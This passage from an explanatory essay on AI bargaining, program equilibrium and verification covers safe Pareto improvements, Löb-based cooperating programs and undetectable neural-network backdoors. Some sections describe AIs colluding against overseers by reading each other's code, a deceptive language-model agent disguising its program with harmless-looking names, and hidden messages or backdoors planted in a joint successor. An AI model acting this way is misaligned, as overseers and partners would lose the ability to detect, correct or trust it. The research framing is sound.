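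The theorem assumes that agents cannot disclose false information and that each can see how the other's program will respond. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have this degree of transparency and commitment. An agent that shows its code may also give away its secrets before the other side has promised anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both programs have agreed to release. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Even then, AIs from different developers might be unable to understand each other's commitments, especially if these are implicit in a neural network's weights. The theorem also leaves open which of many possible outcomes the agents should aim for, so they could still disagree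 about what is fair.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can sometimes make a failed negotiation less harmful without agreeing about who would have won or what is fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original, however they would have played it.

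In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. If both representatives send armies to demand it, the countries fight and score −3 each. If only one demands it, that country scores 2 and the other scores 0. If neither does, each scores 1. The countries can instead order their representatives to send no armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, the countries now get a harmless standoff worth 1 each instead of a war.

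The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other representative does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires each country to be sure that the other's representative really has the altered utility function. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a way to avoid this requirement. The players first promise what they will actually do for each possible pair of moves in a "token game". They then play the token game by each writing down a move and revealing it. Anyone can check afterwards whether they did what they promised.

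In November 2026, Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments between the players. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves:

| Moves | Original scores | Token-game scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
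| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new score is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. The improvement comes from a further move, in which player 2 concedes outright while player 1 dares. This gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, who would never choose it unprompted. A payment of 3 from player 1 to player 2 changes the scores to 5 and 3. If both players write "dare", a random draw makes them both actually dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. They must keep some risk of disaster, because writing "dare" would otherwise become safer and both would have a reason to do it more often.

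Sauerberg and Oesterheld compared their methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Payments made safe improvements substantially more common and larger. But most games that have a safe improvement have several, and the players must still agree on which to use. Payments made this choice harder, because with them every improvement can favour one side or the other.

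An example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda clearly shows the limits of this approach for mergers. A and B are negotiating over the values of a joint successor. A demands a 50 per cent share for its own values, while B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. In the safe improvement, both keep their demands but agree that if the talks fail, each will try to take over without any doomsday device. An improvement of this kind leaves both better off by making failure less harmful, but it doesn't settle the terms of the merger.

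If failing to agree does less damage, agents may also demand more, much as insured people may take less care. The agenda therefore predicts that agents will take part only if their counterparts would have demanded just as much without the arrangement, which is hard to verify. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs programs that renegotiate when their original demands conflict. According to the agenda, the paper gives conditions under which each agent would choose such a program for itself, but these results depend on contested assumptions about how agents that refuse to take part will behave, and on precise knowledge of what each program would have done in other circumstances.

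In a related method, an AI could limit the damage from threats by giving its successor a surrogate goal, an extra dislike of something that doesn't matter to the original goal. A paperclip maker's successor might hate a worthless pattern slightly more than it hates losing paperclips. A rival that wanted concessions would then threaten to print the pattern, and if it carried out the threat, no paperclips would be lost. This works only if the rival believes that the successor will give in as readily to this threat as it would have to a threat against paperclips. The AI may also have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

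### How language models bargain

Current models can negotiate ordinary deals very well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language models bargaining over supply contracts, sometimes with private information. The most capable group had no failed deals and lost only 1.11 percentage points of efficiency, all because of slightly poor contract terms. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* reports that even its strongest agents missed some gains from trade, as the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem would suggest.

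These results count against the idea that AIs will be poor bargainers. They are weaker evidence about mergers, because a company that fails to agree on a supply contract can usually look for another partner, and neither side has to give up its goal or fear attack. Models also do worse with the more unusual remedies. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, on what it calls anecdotal evidence, that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. It is developing tests of whether models make commitments that would rule out such improvements. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run them.

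None of these experiments tests whether AIs can be made to disclose truthfully, and agreement between them depends most on that. If each AI could prove its strength and utility function, neither could gain by lying about them, and the main remaining obstacles would be threats, rival standards and differences in starting assumptions. A useful test would give models a reason to misstate their strength or goals, let their counterparts inspect them, and measure how often the lies succeed. The answer will depend partly on whether an AI can prove that it runs the code it shows.

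## Can agents that read each other's code rely on each other?

Suppose two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma can see each other's true code, and neither can change its own code afterwards. An agent can then do more than make a promise, because it can write code that chooses a move based on what the other agent's code will do.

### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which two players each submit a program that receives the text of the other player's program and then outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of moves.

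Tennenholtz's example is a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If A and B both submit it, each gets 3 (the payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0). If B submits a program with any other text, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch, and neither does A. They cooperate in a single round, without needing reputation or the threat of later punishment.

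*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) recounts that in the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The exact-match requirement is a weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that both copies will defect if one contains an added comment, even though comments have no effect when code runs. They will also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance. Two AIs with different goals won't have identical code, so they could use this method only by handing the decision to a short program whose exact text they had already agreed on.

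### Programs that look for a proof

A sturdier test would depend on what the other program does, not how it is written. Barasz and colleagues studied a program that cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Later papers call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". As long as its proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

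A real program has to stop searching at some point, so DUPOC considers only proofs of up to k characters. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that this limit matters even in a trivial case, where a proof-searching program faces an opponent whose code does nothing but defect. The program can't prove that this opponent will defect if the limit is 10 characters, but it easily can if the limit is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages.

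When DUPOC meets DUPOC, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This is hard to see, because each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will, and neither has a rule for going first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen, around 95 per cent answered that both proof searches would run out and both programs would defect.

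The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that a particular statement is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find that the other cooperates and so cooperate too, making the statement true. The proof system can show this from DUPOC's code, so the proof exists.

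Applied to the two programs, the argument behind the theorem goes like this:

1. Write a sentence, S, that reads: "If this sentence has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
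3. Programs that can find such a proof cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is S itself, so the first three steps have proved S. Since S has a proof, both programs cooperate.

A prediction of mutual defection can't be self-fulfilling in the same way, even though mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation, because DUPOC acts only on proofs of cooperation.

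Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but step 2 needs a proof about another proof, which takes up extra space. Critch showed that the proofs still fit when k is large enough, and that programs written by different people also cooperate if each searches a little longer when the other's code is longer. Critch assumed an efficient proof system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (November 2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the result for one specific system without that assumption, and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Their proof shows that a large enough k exists but doesn't give its value.

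The theorem does not require certainty about what the other program will do. Critch and colleagues also describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q itself. When two of these programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90 per cent when q is 0.95.

Speed need not be a problem either. Searching every possible string of characters for a proof would take impossibly long, but two programs that try the known proof first could finish in a fraction of a second. Tangled code is the more serious obstacle, because DUPOC defects against a program it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about the output of a large neural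 network may be difficult or impossible.

### Programs that simulate each other

Running a program is usually easier than proving something about it. But if each program begins by simulating the other, the simulated program starts another simulation, and this never ends. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a solution that Oesterheld first proposed in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating the other. Otherwise it runs the other program, with its own code as the input, and copies the resulting move.

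When two such programs play each other, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The chain contains 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate.

This is an equilibrium only if ε is small enough. Suppose B submits a program that defects with a small probability δ. Each defection raises B's payoff from 3 to 5, so B gains 2δ on average. But A's program simulates B's with probability 1 − ε, and the simulated program also defects with probability δ. A's program therefore defects with probability (1 − ε)δ, which costs B 3 each time. If δ is so small that both programs almost never defect at once, B gains nothing as long as

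3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, or ε ≤ 1/3

To check larger deviations, let B's program cooperate with probability p. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and B's expected payoff is

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

At p = 1 this equals 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The curve bends downwards, so p = 1 is B's best choice as long as the curve is not falling there. Its slope at p = 1 is 1 − 3ε, which gives the same limit of one third. Constant defection beats constant cooperation only if ε is above one half. If ε is 0.4, a program that always defects gets 2.6, while one that defects one time in six gets about 3.02. The limit also depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld uses a game in which exploiting a cooperator brings 4 instead of 5, and there ε can be as high as two thirds.

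The simulating program can deal with any opponent it can run, even one that nobody understands, such as a neural network. But a program that always defects will exploit it with probability ε, and lowering ε makes the chain of simulations longer. The method also fails if the other program can tell a simulation from the real game, since it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

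With three players, each program has two others to simulate. Each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) more on average, so the number keeps growing if ε is below one half. Simulating one opponent at random avoids this growth, but the program may then punish the wrong player, because when it sees B defect, it can't tell whether B defected unprovoked or was punishing C. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go.

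### When differently built programs meet

Two developers might choose different methods, so it matters whether the methods work together. Oesterheld proved that they mostly do, if one ignores limits on the length of proofs. He compared DUPOC, the simulating program, and two other proof-searching programs:

- **CIMCIC** cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's.
- **PrudentBot** cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. This second test lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone.

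Every pairing of these four leads to mutual cooperation and is an equilibrium, provided ε is small enough and PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's occasional cooperation with defectors. The program that looks for exact copies cooperates with none of them.

The proof for DUPOC against the simulating program shows why programs with such different methods can cooperate. If DUPOC can prove that the simulator will cooperate, DUPOC cooperates. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the simulator, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move. A proof that the simulator cooperates would therefore lead the simulator to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues had already found that proof-searching programs can cooperate even when they use different programming languages or different systems of logic.

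PrudentBot's membership in this group is less certain once proofs have a maximum length. To confirm that DUPOC defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot has to prove that DUPOC finds no proof of cooperation when it searches proofs of up to k characters. Nobody knows whether PrudentBot's own proof can fit within k characters. Duclaux and colleagues show that a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length exists, but whether it cooperates with DUPOC, or even with its own copy, depends on this open question. If the proof is too long, both programs defect.

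Small differences between rules can also reverse the result. Critch and colleagues examined four programs, and their behaviour is hard to guess from their descriptions:

| Program | Rule | Result against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | Defect unless you can prove that the other cooperates | Both cooperate |
| **CUPOD** | Cooperate unless you can prove that the other defects | Both defect |
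| **CIMCIC** | Cooperate if you can prove that your cooperation implies the other's | Both cooperate |
| **DIMCID** | Defect if you can prove that your cooperation implies the other's defection | Both defect |

Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. A proof that both defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and they find it. When CUPOD meets DUPOC, CUPOD cooperates and DUPOC defects. Critch and colleagues had suspected this but could not prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns any proof about one into an equally long proof about the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

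Critch and colleagues, who defined DIMCID, wrote that it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every program. In logic, "if I cooperate, the other defects" is true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore satisfies its test and makes it defect, whatever its opponent does.

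These results suggest that more openness does not always help. Critch and colleagues point out that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If they become more transparent to each other while following a rule like CUPOD's, their reasoning may lead them into conflict. They would do better to adopt a rule like DUPOC's first. Designers of AI agents would have the same reason to check how a rule behaves under full transparency before relying on it.

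### The folk theorem and the choice of equilibrium

Tennenholtz also worked out which results programs can secure. In the version that Cooper and colleagues give, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- **It is feasible.** Some combination of strategies, with each player randomising independently, produces these payoffs on average.
- **It is individually rational.** Each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

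Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, so programs can support any feasible outcome that gives both players at least 1.

Mutual cooperation qualifies, but so does mutual defection. If A submits a program that always defects, B can do no better than submit one too. Very unequal results also qualify. Suppose A's program cooperates half the time and B's always cooperates, but each defects if paired with any other program. A then gets 4 on average and B gets 1.5. B can't gain by switching programs, because A's program would then defect and leave B with at most 1. If B had instead submitted the mirror image of A's program, hoping to get 4 itself, both programs would defect and each player would get 1.

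Reading each other's code therefore helps agents enforce an agreement, but it doesn't help them choose which agreement to make. They could enforce payoffs of 4 and 1.5 just as well as payoffs of 3 each. In a merger, the unequal payoffs correspond to different weights in the joint utility function.

The range of possible results also depends on the type of program. Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare texts, and such programs are fragile. Cooper and colleagues showed that programs that simulate each other can support almost the same range of results if they share a source of random numbers, but not if each has only its own.

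Some evidence suggests that cooperative equilibria are easier to reach than the theorem implies. Duclaux and colleagues worked out every equilibrium among eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, for a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, full defection, and a single mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, whatever mix it started with. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations did. But these simulations model many programs competing and spreading over a long time, and two AIs that have to decide once whether to merge may get no chance to learn from earlier failures.

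The folk theorem also bears on the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky, which depended partly on whether AIs could trust each other in a one-off decision. Duclaux and colleagues treat oversight as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each AI is tempted to report the other, so "cooperation" means colluding against the overseers. Yudkowsky is right that AIs able to read each other's code could sustain such collusion without any threat of later punishment. But both AIs reporting is also an equilibrium, so the theorem does not support the claim that they must collude.

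### Language models that write and read programs

Language models can't yet prove much about one another, but they can read code and predict what it will probably do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's program instead of formal proofs. How well this works depends on how often the models' predictions are right.

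Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and telling names such as "Tit for Tat". It still scored 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by their labels. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

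A simple calculation suggests that this could be accurate enough. Suppose an agent cooperates in a single round whenever a model predicts that its opponent will, and the model is right with probability a. A cooperative opponent then gets 3a on average, and one that defects gets 5(1 − a) + a, or 5 − 4a. Cooperating is at least as good for the opponent if

a ≥ 5/7, or about 71 per cent

At 88 per cent, the cooperator would get 2.64 and the defector 1.48. But nobody had written the test programs to fool a reader, and an opponent who could gain 5 would have a reason to try.

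Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment included such opponents. Two agents, both running the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs for ten successive contests, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. Each Prisoner's Dilemma contest lasted ten rounds. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous contest. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to use deception where it helped.

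Another model, GPT-4o, judged that 90.1 per cent of the programs written after the first contest reacted to the opponent's previous program. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation. Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit weaknesses, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. Still, the deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderate amounts to them.

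The researchers also had the agents play the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. In one contest, a deceptive agent planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. In its written plan, the agent proposed hiding this behind harmless-looking names and reusing parts of the opponent's code so that the program would look familiar. The opponent could have read all of the program's real code and still not understood what it did.

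The experiment is weaker evidence about program equilibrium than its design suggests, because the programs examined their opponent's code much less after the first contest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs that responded to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. Such programs work because the game has ten rounds, and they would offer no protection in a single irreversible decision. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate a changing population, the Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable results, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, agents told simply to maximise their score took over the population.

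### From a single move to a merger

All these results concern a choice between moves that somebody has already defined. In a merger, the move is to hand over one's resources to a joint successor. The paperclip maker (A) and the thumbtack maker (B) show how this can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Take the earlier figures for war and for a joint successor, and suppose that if only one party hands over its resources, the other can seize both regions and make 140 of whatever it wants:

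| | B hands over | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 100, 100 | 0, 140 |
| **A keeps its resources** | 140, 0 | 84, 56 |

Each does better by keeping its resources whatever the other does, so they end up at war. A version of DUPOC could solve this. Each agent would run a program that hands all its resources to the successor if it can prove that the other agent's program will do the same, and otherwise keeps them. By Löb's theorem, both would hand over their resources. The simulating program is a poor choice here, since with probability ε it would surrender everything without checking. Comparing texts becomes useful again, because both programs must refer to exactly the same successor, and the parties will have agreed on its code.

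Dai's proposal instead puts the condition in the successor, so a party that is the only one to hand over would get the result it would get from war, rather than the zero in the table. This removes the dilemma even if the two agents can't read each other's code, but they must be able to read the successor's.

Either way, the commitment has to cover more than the theorems do. A game is over once a program outputs "cooperate", but an agent whose program outputs "hand over" still has to transfer factories, computers and weapons. That takes time, and the agent must be unable to stop halfway if its partner becomes vulnerable. Each agent also needs to know how the successor will behave in every situation it might meet after the handover, when neither agent will have any resources left to correct it.

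## Can agents verify what another AI is running and what it wants?

Program equilibrium assumes that each agent sees the code its opponent runs. An AI about to give up its resources couldn't take this for granted. It would need to know whether its partner runs the code it shows, whether that code implements the stated goal, and whether it will still do so after the handover. The partner might show its real code when nobody can tell what goal the code implements, or reveal its true goal and rewrite itself a day later.

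How sure an agent must be depends on what it could get without a deal. In the example of the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker, a merger gives each party 100, war gives them 84 and 56, and a party that merges with a cheat gets nothing. If c is the probability that the partner is cheating, merging is at least as good as war when

100 × (1 − c) ≥ the party's expected result from war

The thumbtack maker can accept a 44 per cent risk, but the paperclip maker can accept only 16 per cent. The stronger party gains less from a merger, so it needs better proof.

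### Faked code

Some sceptics argue that source code proves nothing, because an AI can write a harmless program just to show others. More capable AIs would be better at this, so on this view the most advanced agents would trust each other least, and any two of them would end up fighting.

Greater intelligence helps agents both deceive and detect deception, so it doesn't settle whether they can verify each other. Dai makes the better argument that a new program is easier to check than one already running. An agent that writes a program inside a test environment it controls knows exactly what code the program contains.

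A public record can also help outsiders check a new system. Its builders could publish the code, film people starting it up at several sites, and copy the films so widely that nobody could alter them all. They could also let others inspect randomly chosen machines. If 5 per cent of the machines ran different code, an inspector who checked 60 of them would miss the fraud only about 5 per cent of the time. But the inspector has to know about every machine, and this approach helps little with an AI that has already run for years without witnesses.

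### Building the successor together

The usual proposal is therefore to stop inspecting the existing AIs and build a joint successor under shared supervision. It has four steps, and each leaves a gap:

1. **Agree on a design.** The AIs bargain over what the successor will pursue and how it will work. Neither has given anything up yet, so they don't need to trust each other's messages. But the design itself may be flawed, and a more capable AI could include a weakness that its partner fails to recognise.
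2. **Build it where both can watch.** Each party checks the code and the hardware during construction, so neither can swap in a different program. This doesn't cover what a party arranged beforehand. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* warns that an agent could secretly change something in its environment before opening itself to inspection. It might, for example, leave a message for the successor to find later.
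3. **Transfer resources gradually.** Each party hands over a little at a time and stops if the other does. An AI could still transfer every factory its partner knows about and keep one that its partner doesn't.
4. **Shut down the originals.** This is supposed to leave nobody pursuing the old goals. But neither party can prove that it has no copies elsewhere, and each would prefer to shut down last.

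Supporters say the AIs could design the process so that any deviation helps the other side. Dai's conditional successor does this when a party openly fails to transfer its resources, but no rule can respond to an undetected deviation.

A hidden copy may pose little danger by itself, because a copy with a few machines could hardly defeat a successor that controls nearly everything. The danger is greater if the copy knows of a weakness in the successor, so a secret design flaw makes hidden copies and withheld resources more valuable. Control over hardware would reduce the risk, as with the chips that run only the treaty-enforcing AI in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

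AIs could also build a judge. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes several AIs of similar ability building a far more capable system whose only job is to decide whether each of them intends to keep its promises. No single AI could secretly bias the judge while the others watched. According to the post, greater intelligence would probably not be enough, because people still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, despite having a map of the connections between them. A commenter objected that researchers know the worm's wiring but not the strength of each connection, whereas AIs could share all of their weights. The judge would also be expensive to run. Two AIs that can't verify a successor would have trouble verifying a judge too, although the judge's narrower purpose might make it easier to check.

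All these methods work better for promises than for threats, because inspection takes effort from both sides and the target of a threat can refuse to inspect.

### Proving which program runs

Hardware attestation lets an agent check whether another AI is running the code it has shown. The manufacturer installs a secret key in the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs the fingerprint with the key. A partner that has inspected the code can check that this fingerprint matches the code's own. Changing even one of a neural network's weights produces a different fingerprint. The partner must trust the manufacturer and be confident that nobody has extracted the key. Attestation also covers only the machines that a party discloses.

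Cryptographic proofs of computation rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The machine that runs a program also generates a proof that this particular program, given a particular input, produced a particular output. Others can check the proof with much less computation than rerunning the program would take. A zero-knowledge proof does the same without revealing the program, which would suit AIs that want to keep their weights secret.

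Neither method shows what the program will do in situations it has not yet faced. A hostile AI could honestly attest to its own code. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a model's weights stay within limits, such as a maximum size, but *ServeGuard* (2026) notes that the kind of hidden payload it studies passes all such checks.

Attestation is more useful for confirming that a program stays the same, because the parties can repeat it. But a successor's weights will keep changing as long as it learns. The parties can tell from a new fingerprint that the weights have changed, but not whether the goal has. They could forbid all changes, which would stop the successor from learning, or allow changes and arrange for someone to inspect each new version after the original AIs have shut down.

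### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even if both AIs have the true weights of a neural network successor, one of them may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes what a model does when its input contains a secret trigger. The successor might pursue the joint goal until it encounters the trigger and then serve only the AI that planted the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, given standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it.

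Their first construction can add a backdoor to any model, but the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from testers who can't look inside the model. It responds to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, and finding such an input without the signing key is as hard as forging a signature.

Their second construction withstands a full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a simple type of model that calculates many features of an input x, each of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a random list of numbers and b is a random number. The model then multiplies each feature by a trained weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total is its answer. A cheat chooses every g so that, for a secret vector k, the product g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn:

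cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

All the features change sign, so the answer does too. To anyone without k, the lists of numbers look random. Telling them apart from random ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe have no efficient solution. The guarantee depends on that belief being correct, and it doesn't apply to a tester with unlimited computing power.

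Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with two ordinary scientific programming libraries. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. These tests show that the construction works in practice, but only the proof rules out the possibility that a better test would find a difference.

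The 2022 result has two limits. Its constructions that withstand full inspection cover only networks with a single hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key to the cosine-based backdoor can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

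Two results from 2026 go further:

- **Deep networks.** Bogdanov and colleagues plant backdoors that no detector can reliably find, however much computing power it has. For any input, the key gives a different input that the network treats as almost the same, and nobody else can efficiently find such pairs. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, its later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.
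- **Image classifiers.** Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant backdoors in ordinary pretrained classifiers. On a standard set of small pictures, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and three existing detection methods did little better than guessing. The backdoor cost up to about 8 percentage points of accuracy. Their proof compares the backdoored model with a version of the original that has random noise in its weights, so it shows that a tester can't tell the backdoor from harmless noise.

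The evidence for language models is weaker. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers them, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that its method relies on a form of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use and requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

Nobody has proved that an AI could hide a complete goal in this way, but an AI that wanted to cheat might only need to change one of the successor's decisions at the right moment. These results make it unsafe to assume that an agent with all of a network's weights can rule out a betrayal.

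### How joint training would help

Building a successor together would remove some of these opportunities. The cosine-based backdoor and the one for deep networks both require control of the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the party checking the model could supply these numbers, or that several parties could generate them using a protocol that works as long as one of them is honest. Two AIs could each commit to a secret number, then reveal and combine the two numbers. A cryptographic proof could then show that the training followed the agreed procedure, though producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

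This works best when one party only supplies computing power. A client that also depends on the other party's expertise is much harder to protect, and a weaker AI merging with a stronger one would be in that position. The weaker AI could confirm that the training followed the plan without understanding what the plan would produce.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor through training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor has no cryptographic protection if its secret enters the model only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from such examples, a defender with the same number of them can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct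 the trigger rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was too hard to learn.

The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which an AI inspecting a finished model may not have. Two AIs that supervised the training would both have the data, but they would still have to work out which examples mattered.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how to remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

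Suppose a program adds whole numbers, starting again from zero at a fixed limit as a clock does, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y despite these errors, a user can choose a random number u, use the program to calculate x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The random number cancels out. All three calculations are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61 per cent. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who had corrupted one particular sum would gain almost nothing, because the program would hardly ever calculate that sum directly.

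Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the idea to machine learning. They assume nothing about the suspect model, but they assume that the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function. That second assumption is a serious obstacle for a merger, because the parties would need to know that the best decisions for their joint goal follow such a pattern. There is no reason to expect that those decisions would do so for a successor that manages a civilisation's resources.

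Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. A guard could instead check every input for a trigger as the model runs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that this is sometimes possible even when nobody can tell from the model alone whether it has a backdoor. But the guard would have to keep working after the original AIs shut down, so they would first need to verify the guard as well.

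### When agents see only part of each other

Two AIs would probably have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues extend program equilibrium to this case. Each program receives probabilities for which program its opponent is running, instead of the opponent's code. These probabilities might come from test questions or from knowing which company built the opponent.

Duclaux and colleagues say that an agent has "undetectable deviations" if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other agent observes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose B cooperates because of what it has observed about A. If A can switch to a program that looks the same to B but defects, B still cooperates and A gets 5 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents have undetectable deviations, the results they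 can reach in equilibrium are exactly those of the ordinary game (leaving aside equilibria in which agents choose their programs at random), which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

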